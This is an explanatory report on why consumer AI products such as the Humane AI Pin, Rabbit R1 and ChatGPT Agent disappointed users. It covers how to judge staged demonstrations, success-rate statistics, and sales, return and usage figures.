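# What failed consumer AI products show about the gap between demonstrations and usefulness

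## Demonstrations, usefulness and the products examined

The Humane AI Pin was a small computer that its owner wore on clothing and spoke to. Humane, an American start-up, introduced it in a video. *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (Lazzaro, 2025) recounts that the company pitched it as a device without a screen or apps, through which people would talk to large language models, the kind of AI system that drives ChatGPT. The blog Boing Boing (2024) described the promise as freeing owners from their phones. In April 2024 David Pierce, who reviewed the Pin for the technology site The Verge, tested it on one of the easier jobs a phone does. Pierce hoped to leave the phone at home on a walk or a run and still have music, so he asked the Pin for "Texas Hold 'Em" by Beyoncé. Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, reprinted the reply, which reported that no songs had been found and gave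 instructions about creating a "PlayMusic action" that no customer could have acted on.

Other consumer AI products have impressed people in demonstrations and disappointed them later. Rabbit's R1, a pocket device, shipped in 2024 with many features that did not work. Apple promised a smarter version of Siri, its voice assistant, in 2024 and took two more years to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and has since withdrawn it. The reasons differ by product, and distinguishing them requires a few precise terms.

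A *demonstration* shows a product on tasks, and under conditions, that its maker chose. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), gives sample requests such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. Makers have to choose, since nobody can show everything, but viewers don't learn how the product handles the tasks left out. Sometimes even the chosen tasks go badly. The blog 512 Pixels noted wrong answers in Humane's first video of the Pin and slow replies in a later one, so an attentive viewer had some warning before the reviews appeared.

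*Usefulness* is the benefit that a person gets from a product on their own tasks, compared with what they would otherwise use. That alternative is the *baseline*, and for most of these products it is a phone. This is a high standard for a new device. Cult of Mac reported that the Pin could not set a timer, so it was less useful than a phone for that task. It also cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $987 over the first year, on top of whatever the owner still paid for a phone. For ChatGPT Agent, the baseline is doing the job in one's own browser, or asking ordinary ChatGPT for advice and doing the clicking oneself.

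Demand before release is weak evidence of usefulness. Michigan Public (2024) reported in February that Rabbit had counted more than 80,000 preorders for the R1 before shipping it to customers. Those people ordered based on a demonstration and what the company had promised.

An *assistant* is software that answers requests and carries out small actions, usually by voice or chat. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself to finish a task. The border between them is blurry in practice. OpenAI now offers both under two tabs in ChatGPT, and it advises customers to use Chat for an answer or a short draft and Work for a finished result such as a slide deck. The software developer Simon Willison found this advice almost useless because he had used Chat for all of those jobs for years. Willison (2026) shows in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that Work differs from Chat mostly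 in having a full web browser, files that persist between sessions, and tasks that run on a schedule. Instead of relying on the maker's labels, a reviewer can count how many actions a system takes before the user has to do something again.

### How a request travels

A spoken request to an assistant usually goes through these steps:

1. The device records the speech. On the R1, with the voice software that Belshaw (2026) describes in *A European voice assistant for the Rabbit r1*, the user holds down a side button, speaks and lets go.
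2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. Some newer models skip this step and take in the sound directly.
3. A language model interprets the text. It either writes an answer or picks a tool, meaning any program that it can call on: a music service, a calendar, a web search.
4. Software runs the tool with the details that the model supplies, such as a song title and an artist, and sends back a result or an error.
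5. The device speaks the result or shows it.

The steps often happen in different places. The Pin sent each request through Humane's own servers, which Pierce called "at best quite slow and at worst a total failure". Belshaw's software for the R1 contacts Mistral, a European AI provider, directly from the device. Each extra stop adds delay and one more thing that can break.

The Beyoncé reply suggests where the request went wrong. The Pin had the title and the singer's name right, including the accent (which it printed as a computer code), so it had heard Pierce correctly. But the text it searched for began with the word "Play", and the rest of the message concerned a music action with "slots" to fill in. Most likely, the model gave the music tool the whole sentence instead of a separate title and artist, and the device then passed on to Pierce a correction meant for the model. An outsider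 cannot be sure of this from one message. A fault in interpreting the request and calling the tool needs a different repair from a fault in the microphone.

Some requests fail because the device has no tool to carry them out. The Pin had no timers and no access to its owner's calendar, and a better language model alone would not have changed that. The R1 was also short of tools. Fortune (2024) reported that it worked with just four services at launch.

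ChatGPT Agent took a more general approach. OpenAI gave it a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal (a command line for running programs) and connections to apps such as Gmail, so that it could in principle use any website a person could. According to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent*, the system took a screenshot of its browser window, used it to choose the next action, clicked or typed, and checked the new screen for errors. It repeated these steps many times within one request. When a site wanted a password, it stopped so that the user could take over the browser and log in. It was also trained to ask permission before an action with real consequences, such as a purchase. These pauses protect users, but they also mean that users still had some work to do on tasks that OpenAI said the product handled "from start to finish".

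### The products

Five products supply most of the evidence, and they have fared very differently. Humane stopped selling the Pin in February 2025, when HP agreed to buy its assets, and customers' Pins stopped working at the end of that month. Rabbit no longer makes the R1 and plans no second model, though it was still selling the remaining stock in September 2026, as TechSpot reported in *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). In 2024 a Rabbit spokeswoman spoke of a device that would "perform tasks from end to end". The company's current pitch, which Downes (2026) quotes in *rabbit r1*, is more modest and lists AI conversations, translation and voice recordings.

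Apple released its new Siri assistant later than promised. It announced the new Siri on 8 June 2026, along with a collaboration on Google's Gemini AI (Hall, *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features*, 2026). The announcement came two years after the original promise (Park, *Apple Unveils Smarter Siri and iOS 27 at WWDC 2026*, 2026). The public got the assistant in September with the iPhone software iOS 27 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

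Amazon has been extending Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its voice assistant, to more devices and countries. Alexa+ comes free with a Prime membership and runs on Echo speakers, in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). In October 2026 Amazon announced tablets built around Alexa+ (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). Later that month the company opened early access in Japan (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

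| Product and maker | Dates | Price | Promise | State in December 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pin, Humane | Reviews April 2024 | $699 plus $24 a month; $499 from October 2024 | A wearable without screen or apps, in place of the phone | Off sale; service ended February 2025 | Lazzaro; Boing Boing |
| R1, Rabbit | Shown January 2024 | $199 | Tasks "from end to end" | Out of production; last stock on sale in September | Michigan Public; TechSpot |
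| New Siri, Apple | Promised 2024; released 14 September 2026 | No separate charge | A smarter assistant | In use with iOS 27 | Park; AppleInsider |
| Alexa+, Amazon | Announced February 2025; Japan 29 October 2026 | Free with Prime; in Japan 3,000 yen a month for others after early access | A personal assistant with generative AI | In use; early access in Japan | Hively; ケータイ Watch |
| ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI | Launched 17 July 2025 | Part of paid ChatGPT plans | Complex tasks from start to finish | Withdrawn; ChatGPT Work replaces it | OpenAI; OpenAI help article |

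### Delay, unreliability and unclear purpose

Products of this sort fail their users in three main ways. One is *delay*, or latency, the time between the end of a request and a usable result. According to the news site OSnews, the Pin took dozens of seconds to reply. Edited footage easily hides delay, and TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* singled out some uncut takes as useful because they showed how long the Pin took to respond.

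*Reliability* is how dependably a system succeeds when someone repeats, rewords or disturbs the task. The reviewer for Inverse found that the Pin failed questions it had earlier answered correctly, which a tester who asked each question once would have missed. Unreliability is a bigger problem in a *multistep task*, which succeeds only if a series of dependent actions succeeds. An agent that picks the wrong date on the first page of a booking site can still book the wrong night even if it does every later step correctly.

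A product has an unclear purpose when people cannot name a task for which they would choose it over the baseline. *The rise of AI gadgets*, in the design magazine Domus, called a group of gadgets that included the Pin and the R1 solutions in search of a problem, and said most of them could have been an app. Tony Fadell, the designer known as the father of the iPod, said in a 2026 talk at MIT that these first devices had met no real need, according to 新浪网's *“iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026). Pierce was less sure. After nearly two weeks with the Pin, Pierce thought that a phone is bad at quite a few things, because a person who picks it up to check the time can end up on TikTok. On that view, the Pin had a purpose but was too slow and broken to serve it. Because the Pin so rarely worked, reviews of it cannot settle which view is right.

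This disagreement affects the order in which to check a product. A judge should first write down some tasks of their own and the baseline for each, since waiting times and success rates mean little without them. Delay is the easiest thing to check next, because it takes a stopwatch and an afternoon. Reliability takes longer, since the judge has to repeat the same tasks many times, preferably over several days. Purpose comes last, because it takes weeks of ordinary use to see whether people keep coming back, and people abandon slow or unreliable products whether or not they had a use for them. Low use of a product that has already failed on delay or reliability is therefore almost no evidence about its purpose.

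A company deciding what to build should probably consider purpose first, because speed won't rescue a gadget that nobody needs. Someone testing a finished product can start with the easier checks and may never need to assess its purpose.

### Why each finding needs its date

Agents have improved greatly since 2024, and some of the verdicts on these products quickly became outdated. Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc* repeats its reviewer's description of the R1 as "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything", but that review judged the launch software. Rabbit's own timeline, *building in public*, says the first update came one week after the first deliveries and made battery performance up to five times better. By November 2024, Fortune reported, the R1's software could interact with any website, whereas at launch it had worked with four services. Rabbit's chief executive, Jesse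 Lyu, counts about 50 updates over the past year and a half. These are the company's claims about itself, and neither they nor a review from the spring of 2024 can show how well the newer software works.

OpenAI's product dated just as quickly. At its launch in July 2025, ChatGPT Agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets on which people scored 71.3%. OpenAI has since marked the launch post as outdated. A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work as an agent that can stay with a project for hours. This is again the maker's description, but Willison, who has no stake in the product, called it "very powerful" as well as extraordinarily confusing. Seven weeks after its launch, he had 171 session folders on its file system, or about three for each day. One enthusiastic developer is not a good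 guide to how the average subscriber uses the product, but reviewers of the Pin did not report this kind of repeated use.

Siri's reception has changed too. After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026) reviewed it favourably in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*.

New gadgets also face stronger competition than the Pin did. A new gadget in December 2026 has to beat a phone that may already have the new Siri or the Alexa+ app. Rabbit has adjusted to this. Its latest software, OS3, works through a browser, Telegram or iMessage and controls computers that people already own, and the R1 is now just one optional way to use it.

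## How to find out what a demonstration shows

Most people first see a new assistant or agent in a launch video or on a keynote stage, before they can try it themselves. How much they can learn from the demonstration depends on who chose the task, how many attempts the maker made, whether the footage was live or edited, what network and hardware the system ran on, and whether a person helped out of view. Makers seldom disclose all of this at the time, though several have disclosed some of it later, under pressure from viewers or journalists.

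### Who chose the task

The maker of a product nearly always chooses the tasks in its demonstration. Suppose an assistant handles a quarter of ordinary requests perfectly and fails the rest every time. Its maker can try twenty requests, find about five that work, and show those five live, repeatedly, without a mistake. Nothing has been faked, but the audience has learned nothing about the other fifteen. A reviewer who supplies a new request, or rewords one of the maker's, will usually learn more from that one attempt than from watching several more that the maker chose.

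Humane chose its own tasks for the ten-minute video that launched the AI Pin in November 2023, and the Pin still got two of them wrong. When Imran Chaudhri, a co-founder, asked about the next solar eclipse, the Pin gave the right date, 8 April 2024, but named Exmouth in Australia and East Timor as the best places to watch, although the eclipse would cross North America (Cult of Mac reproduced the reply). Chaudhri then held up some almonds and asked how much protein they contained, and the Pin answered 15 grams. A viewer pointed out that 15 grams would take about 60 almonds, according to Neowin's *Humane fixes promo video where its AI Pin gave wrong answers*.

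Humane explained both errors in a statement on its Discord server, which Khan reprinted in full in *Humane says two pre-recorded AI Pin demos had incorrect results*. The company said it had filmed with pre-release software. Because of a bug, the Pin had given the viewing location of an earlier eclipse, and its protein figure was for half a cup of almonds instead of the number in Chaudhri's hand. These explanations are believable. The Pin had apparently recognised the almonds and then given the figure for a standard portion, although the task seemed to test whether it could judge how many almonds its owner was holding.

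Two wrong answers in an edited advertisement are poor evidence of how often the Pin went wrong, but better evidence of how carefully Humane checked its facts. 512 Pixels asked whether anyone at the company had checked the answers or whether everyone had trusted them. Viewers could have caught both errors in a minute or two with a search engine, and the same check is worth doing on any factual answer in a launch video. The original version of a video is also worth finding, because Humane soon replaced its own with one that had the correct answers, and later visitors to its website saw no sign of the problem.

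### How many attempts the maker made

A maker who films a task several times can publish the best take. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a system that succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that five takes all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so its maker has about an 83% chance of getting at least one good take.

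| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a good take in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A good clip is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because the maker may have recorded several attempts and shown only the best. In a single attempt, a system that works 90% of the time is three times as likely to produce a good clip as one that works 30% of the time, so the clip is some evidence for the better system. In five attempts, the chances of getting at least one good clip are nearly 100% and 83%, so the clip barely helps to tell the systems apart.

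The same arithmetic can be used to work back from the result to the success rate. If the true success rate were 5%, a single attempt would work only one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one try therefore shows only that the success rate is above about 5%. If the clip was the best of five attempts, that lower bound drops to about 1%. If nobody outside the company knows the number of attempts, the clip gives no lower bound above zero.

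A system can still have a fairly high failure rate after a long run without failures. If it fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* clean tries in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 20 clean tries the failure rate could still be about 15%, and a tester would need around 300 to support a rate below 1%. (The shortcut is rough for small *n*. For ten tries it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.) Published bounds sometimes differ a little because they use different conventions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives 83.2% as the lowest success rate consistent with 20 successes in 20 trials. That bound is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bound used here puts the whole 5% at one end and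 gives 86%.

When a maker publishes a success rate instead of a clip, the number of trials matters. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test for robot-control software, warns that with ten trials the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 trials it is about 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% system from a 70% system takes roughly 356 trials of each. If a company says an update raised success from 60% to 70% based on twenty trials, the difference may be due to chance.

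Makers rarely publish how many attempts a demonstration took. Google came closer than most in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post about a video of its Gemini AI model. Alexander Chen, a creative director at the company, gave the model a puzzle with a hidden message and wrote, "We have gotten Gemini to solve it". That would be true whether Gemini succeeded on its only attempt or once in fifty. Chen also admitted that Gemini did not always follow a ball hidden under shuffled cups, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

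### Live or edited

The video Chen was explaining came out on 6 December 2023 and appeared to show a person chatting with an AI that listened, watched through a camera and replied at once. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared the footage with Google's account and found that staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, not voice or video. In the video, the presenter squeezes a rubber duck, it squeaks, and the AI works out what it is made of. The staff had actually shown Gemini a photograph of the duck and typed that it squeaked when squeezed.

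Google had disclosed some of this from the start. A caption at the beginning of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout", and Google wrote in the description that it had reduced latency and shortened Gemini's replies. But viewers had to click a "more" button to read the description, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, and then follow a link to learn how Google had made the film. The caption didn't mention the still images or the typing, which mattered much more than the shortened sequences.

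Google's executives defended the video. At a conference five days later, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's Assistant, called it "completely real" because the prompts and the responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, a research leader on Gemini, wrote that it illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like", according to Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Hsiao's defence is about the model's outputs, and Google may well have been right about those. But Vinyals's wording concedes that the experience on screen, a fluent spoken conversation about live video, was an illustration, which is hard to reconcile with "completely real". A viewer could reasonably conclude that Gemini was good at reasoning about pictures, but the video was no evidence of its speed or of how well it handled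 speech and moving images.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), an American advertising watchdog, also inquired into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to stop listing the video on its own and to show it only alongside the blog post. The NAD then closed the case without ruling on whether the original had misled people.

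Cuts also let a maker choose the best take of each task. Consider a video of six tasks by a system that succeeds at each one 30% of the time. With five takes per task, the maker has about a one-in-three chance of a flawless video. In a single uncut run of all six, the chance is 0.3^6, or about one in 1,400, and the maker would need about 950 attempts for an even chance of a flawless one. A long uncut sequence of varied tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of reliability than the same tasks with cuts between them.

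Live demonstrations are stronger evidence still, because presenters can't cut a failure the audience has already seen. In August 2024, at a launch event for Google's Pixel phones, product director David Citron photographed a concert poster and asked Gemini to check whether he was free on that date. Gemini froze and showed an error twice, then worked on the third try after Citron switched phones, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Bay Area. An editor would have kept only the third attempt, but the live audience learned that the feature existed and was still unreliable. It could not have learned as much from the prerecorded film in which Apple had presented the new Siri two months earlier.

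### Network and hardware

A demonstration can go well because someone has arranged conditions that customers will never have. Humane's AI Pin projected text onto its owner's palm with a laser that used so much power that the device overheated. Humane's executives often chilled the Pin on ice packs before showing it to prospective partners and investors, so that it would last longer, three people familiar with the showings told The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Daring Fireball in *The New York Times: 'How the Humane AI Pin Flopped'* (2024). Humane did not deny it, and a spokesperson said that "external cooling measures are common early in a product development cycle", according to Tan, in *The Humane AI Pin's laser display was so hot*. The people who described the ice packs made much the same point.

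That defence is fair for a prototype. An investor who watched a chilled Pin could learn that the laser display worked and was readable, but not how long it would run at room temperature, which was crucial for a device that people would wear all day. The heat problem also continued after release. The same spokesperson promised an update to address heat and battery problems that customers had reported, and David Pierce's review, as 512 Pixels pointed out, likened the Pin to a hand warmer. Anyone invited to a private showing could have tested for overheating by asking to keep the device switched on for an hour without ice packs.

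Special arrangements can also make a product look worse than it is. At Meta's Connect event in September 2025, two live demonstrations of the company's smart glasses failed. In one, a chef named Jack Mancuso asked Live AI, a feature that gives the assistant a continuous view through the glasses, how to begin a steak sauce. The assistant kept repeating that he had already combined the base ingredients. In the other, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried and failed four times to answer a video call on the new Ray-Ban Display glasses. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* describes both incidents. Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi on stage, and Fortune's headline the next day repeated his explanation (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*).

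Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different account. When Mancuso said the words that start Live AI, the loudspeakers carried them through the hall and started it on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed the building's Live AI traffic to a development server to protect the demonstration, and the glasses overwhelmed it. "We DDoS'd ourselves," Bosworth said, referring to an attack that floods a server with traffic. TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* reported that the rehearsal had gone smoothly, with far fewer glasses in the building.

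Bosworth's account explains why the service struggled, but not why it made a confident statement about ingredients that Mancuso had yet to combine. An overloaded server would normally respond slowly or not at all. UploadVR suggested that the server might have been replaying stored answers from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. No public evidence settles this. UploadVR's own reporter had used Live AI and found that it worked as Meta described.

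The call failed because of a bug. According to Bosworth, the display went to sleep just as the first call arrived. Two processes in the software then interfered with each other (a race condition), and the answer button never appeared, even for the later calls. Zuckerberg's four failures had a single cause, so they provide about as much evidence as one failure. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share the same setup.

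Bosworth added that Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering the bug. Taken literally, a hundred successful calls are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. A fault that spoiled 1% of calls would have had about a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred tests, and someone who took ten calls a week would then encounter it about every ten weeks. TweakTown's *Meta explains how its 'next big thing' fell flat on its face* reported Bosworth's view that these were failures of the demonstration and not of the product, which is therefore only partly convincing. The overloaded server was specific to the event, but the race condition was in the glasses' own software, so a customer could have encountered it at home.

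The wake phrase failure was partly specific to the event, since few customers will ever sit in a hall full of Meta glasses, but a loudspeaker can trigger anyone's glasses. Road to VR's *Why Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Failed on Stage at Connect* called the accident foreseeable, because television advertisements had been setting off Google and Amazon speakers for years. Meta's assistant also could not check whether the voice belonged to the glasses' owner, which UploadVR noted that rival assistants can do for sensitive commands.

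If the development server had held up, the audience would have watched a good demonstration running on a service that customers do not use. Anyone judging a demonstration should therefore ask whether the device on show uses the same model, servers and network as the public version.

### Whether a person helped unseen

When a person helps an AI system, a success shows what the two can do together, not what the system can do alone. Google's staff helped Gemini through their prompts. When they showed it pictures of a hand playing rock, paper, scissors, they added a hint that it was a game. Before the cup trick, according to Chen, they told the model where the ball was and worked through two example swaps, writing down the ball's new position after each.

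The map game is harder to reconcile with Google's assurance to the BBC that the video showed real prompts and outputs. In the video, the presenter asks for a game idea, and the AI seems to invent one in which it gives clues and the player points to a country. In Google's written account, a person had described the game in the prompt and given examples of a wrong and a right guess. According to the published record, then, a person invented the game, though perhaps the staff ran both versions and published only one.

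Viewers are bad at noticing hidden help, at least in videos of robots. Nakajima showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries and asked whether a person was controlling each robot remotely (*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, 2026). Those who saw the videos without any explanation were right 52.4% of the time, little better than chance. They did better on the remotely controlled robots (64.7%) than on the ones acting alone (44.6%), which suggests many people suspected a hidden operator whether or not there was one.

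Another group saw each video with a text that stated whether a person was in control and explained how to tell. Their accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher. Nakajima concludes that the field should adopt standard disclosures. The gain was statistically significant, but it was small for people who had the answer on the screen. The videos all came from Nakajima's own robotics institute, and the viewers were members of the public answering a survey. A professional reviewer would presumably read the label more carefully. Still, the result suggests that asking the maker directly is better than trusting one's eye.

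A useful question about an assistant or agent is whether its maker will release every input the system received, including typed instructions, example answers, and any clicks or corrections by a person. Google's blog post included many of these inputs for Gemini, which let journalists compare the video with what had happened.

### What a demonstration can prove

Demonstrations can legitimately be used to prove that something is possible. One real success shows that a system can do a task, however many attempts it took. Gemini worked out from a few still pictures that a magician had palmed a coin, and a developer deciding whether to build on the model could learn something from that. Staging is reasonable for the same purpose, because a team with a fragile prototype has to keep it running long enough for someone to see the idea, as Humane did with ice packs.

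But a demonstration proves only that a product can work under the conditions shown. It doesn't establish how often the product works, which matters to buyers because an assistant that sets an alarm correctly three times in ten is worse than none. The defence that a product is at an early stage also no longer holds once the company starts selling it. Humane filmed its launch video with unfinished software, but by then it was advertising the Pin to customers.

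Bosworth gave a better defence of live demonstrations when he said that people can check them against independent trials. Critics had tried the glasses and praised them, and UploadVR notes that The Verge and other outlets had made video calls that worked. Those trials are better evidence than the failed call on stage or a flawless film would have been, though the company still sets the terms of any session it hosts. Outsiders do not always get to try a product when it is announced. At Connect 2026, Meta announced the Muse Charm, a pendant that carries its AI assistant, and promised to release it before Christmas. *My point of view about the Meta Connect 2026 keynote* (Skarredghost, 2026) reports that attendees could not try it there.

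A clip would be far more informative if the product's maker published the number of attempts beside it. Nine successes in ten attempts over an ordinary phone connection, with no takes discarded, would support a success rate above about 61% on that task. Viewers can't estimate a success rate from a clip that is the best of an unknown number of takes.

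## How to work out why a device failed: the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Once a product is on sale, there is much better evidence than a demonstration. Reviewers try it on their own tasks, customers keep it or return it, and employees talk to journalists. But this evidence usually fits several explanations. Many people had decided before the AI Pin shipped that nobody needed one, and its collapse seemed to prove them right, but the Pin was also slow and often wrong. It helps to settle what happened to a product before asking why, and to collect individual complaints before reading anyone's theory about them.

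### How badly the AI Pin sold

Nearly everything outsiders know about the Pin's sales comes from The Verge's *Humane’s daily returns are outpacing sales*, an August 2024 article based on internal data and conversations with people who knew the figures. Humane had hoped to ship about 100,000 Pins in the first year. In four months it shipped around 10,000 Pins and accessories. Between May and August customers returned more Pins than they bought, and the number still in customers' hands fell from about 8,000 in June to about 7,000 in August. Zoz Cuccias, a Humane spokesperson, said the article contained inaccuracies, "including the financial data", but would not say what they were.

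Quartz, MacRumors (*Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales*) and Mc Gowran (2024, *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns*) also reported the figures, but all three credited The Verge, so the four articles amount to one source.

The Pin's *return rate*, the share of units sold that buyers sent back, is hard to state. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* took the 10,000 as Pins sold and the 7,000 as Pins kept, which implies 3,000 returns, or 30%. But The Verge's data also showed lifetime sales of just over $9 million and returns of more than $1 million, or about 11%.

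The 30% return rate is probably too high. Three thousand Pins at $699 each would be worth $2.1 million, and a reporter who had seen that number is unlikely to have described it as more than $1 million. Some of the 10,000 items were accessories, so Humane had shipped fewer than 10,000 Pins. The shipped total may also include about 1,000 orders that customers cancelled before Humane shipped them. In that case Humane shipped 9,000 units and took back 2,000, worth about $1.4 million, which fits the leaked value of the returns much better.

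The 11% figure is probably too low. Sales of $9 million divided by 10,000 items comes to $900 an item, well above the price of a Pin, so the sales total must include something besides the basic device. It could include subscription fees, more expensive versions of the Pin or cancelled orders, each of which would lower the percentage even if no more customers were satisfied.

| Assumption | Pins shipped | Pins returned | Return rate |
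|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 items were Pins | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| The 10,000 includes 1,000 cancelled orders | 9,000 | 2,000 | 22% |
| Customers returned $1 million of goods, all of it Pins at $699 | 8,430 | 1,430 | 17% |
| Value of returns divided by value of sales | not needed | not needed | 11% |

If "more than $1 million" means between $1 million and $2 million, and nearly all of it was for Pins at full price, customers had returned about 1,430 to 2,860 Pins. Another 7,000 had not been returned, so the return rate was between 17% and 29%. A fifth to a quarter is a reasonable guess. The rate was still rising in August.

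Returns can outpace sales even when most buyers keep the product. Suppose a company delivers 8,000 preorders in April and sells only 500 more units by August. If 10% of the April buyers return theirs, the company takes back 800 units in a period when it sold 500, though nine buyers in ten kept the product. The headline finding that the Pin's returns outpaced its sales is therefore mostly evidence that new demand dried up almost immediately.

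### How many people used the R1

Rabbit sold far more devices than Humane. Its chief executive, Jesse Lyu, told TechRadar in 2025 (*rabbit returns*) that the company had shipped over 100,000 R1s and that its return rate was below 5%. He gave the same figures in September 2026, according to TechSpot. No leaked data confirms or contradicts them.

The R1's low return rate is compatible with almost nobody using it, so TechRadar's writer was generous in taking it as a sign that customers were pretty happy with the device. The R1 cost $199 and had no subscription, so an owner who lost interest could leave it in a drawer. A Pin owner who lost interest still owed $24 a month and could get $699 back, which was a strong reason to return it.

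Usage figures would settle the matter, but Rabbit has published only partial ones. In September 2024 Fast Company quoted Lyu as saying that about 5,000 people used the R1 daily. 9to5Google's *Rabbit says only 5,000 people use the R1 daily* repeated this and calculated that 5% of the units were in use. The Verge's *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time* also gave the figure as daily users at first. It added a correction on 7 October, after Lyu said that Fast Company had misquoted him and that he had meant concurrent users, the number of people using the device at the same time.

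The two meanings imply very different amounts of use. If an average of 5,000 people are using a device at any moment, that is 5,000 × 24 = 120,000 hours of use a day. Spread over 100,000 devices, it comes to 72 minutes a day for every R1 sold. If only a fifth of the owners were still using theirs, each would have to spend six hours a day on it. No reviewer described using it this much, and Lyu later said that Rabbit had not expected people to carry the device around. More likely, the 5,000 was a peak, or it counted every R1 that was switched on and connected to Rabbit's servers, including those nobody was talking to.

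So The Verge was too quick to repeat its conclusion that "almost nobody" was using the R1 after it changed the definition. A true average of 5,000 simultaneous users would have made the R1 a hit. But Lyu's correction doesn't show that people used it much, because he did not say how Rabbit counted.

Another of Rabbit's claims fails a similar check. In June 2024 the company said it had sold 130,000 units and that usage was doubling every two weeks, according to tech360.tv's *Rabbit Sells 130,000 R1 Units, Claims Early Bugs are Mostly Fixed* (2024). Fourteen weeks at that rate is seven doublings, a factor of 128, so the R1 would have needed only about 40 users in June to reach 5,000 in late September. Either the doubling stopped soon after Rabbit announced it, or the company was counting something other than users.

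Someone judging the device would want to know its *retention*, the share of people who started using it and still use it after a stated time. Rabbit could have reported, for example, what fraction of the people who set up an R1 in May 2024 made a request in the last week of September. A count of daily or concurrent users combines early owners who kept using the device with people who just got it.

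The sales figures do support the conclusion that most people who bought an R1 ordered it before any customer or reviewer had one at home. In an interview with Lyu soon after the launch event, Inverse put preorders since January at 100,000. Two and a half years later, Rabbit's count was still "more than 100,000". The rounded figure could leave out a few tens of thousands of later sales, but a company with 200,000 customers would have said so.

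### Sorting the complaints

The verdict is the least useful part of a review for working out why a device failed. Engadget's *Rabbit R1 hands-on* recalls that Engadget had given the Pin 50 out of 100 and that Wired and The Verge had each given it 4 out of 10. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer on YouTube, called the Pin the worst product he had ever reviewed and the R1 barely reviewable. Repairing either device would require details that these verdicts leave out: what the reviewer asked for in each attempt, what the device did, and what would have had to change for the request to succeed.

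Sorted this way, complaints about the two devices fall into five groups: delay, wrong or failed answers, missing functions, hardware faults, and no advantage over a phone.

| Complaint | AI Pin | Rabbit R1 | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Replies took up to dozens of seconds (OSnews) | Much of the work happened "slowly" in the cloud (TechRadar) | Faster models and fewer steps between request and result |
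| Wrong or failed answers | Could not find a Beyoncé song; failed questions it had answered earlier (Cult of Mac, Inverse) | A long list of advertised features did not work at launch (Engadget) | Better models, and fewer errors in passing requests to other software |
| Missing functions | No timer and no access to the owner's calendar (Cult of Mac) | Could not order cola from Amazon, because it worked with only four services | New connections to other services |
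| Hardware faults | Overheated; the charging case was a fire risk (MacRumors) | Short battery life; could run flat while idle | New parts, or software that uses less power |
| No advantage over a phone | Engadget's reviewer struggled to see whom it was for (Engadget) | Too limited to replace a phone or to accompany one (TechRadar) | A job that the device does better than a phone |

Some complaints are hard to classify. In Tom's Guide's *What's next for Rabbit?* (2025), Lyu recalled that Rabbit had said on stage that the R1's agent could do four things, but buyers immediately asked it to order a dozen cans of Coke from Amazon, and it failed. This looks like a failed answer to the customer, but an engineer would call it a missing function, since Amazon was not among the four services. A better language model would have understood the request equally well and still not have placed the order.

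Lyu thought it unfair that people blamed Rabbit for this. He has a point about the wording of the keynote, but a device that accepts any spoken sentence doesn't show its owner where its abilities end. Phone owners can see which apps they have, but R1 owners learned that a function was missing only when they asked for it and were let down. Rabbit seems to have accepted this eventually, because its September 2025 redesign, rabbitOS 2, arranged the R1's functions on a set of coloured cards. Engadget found that the cards made it much easier to see what the device could do.

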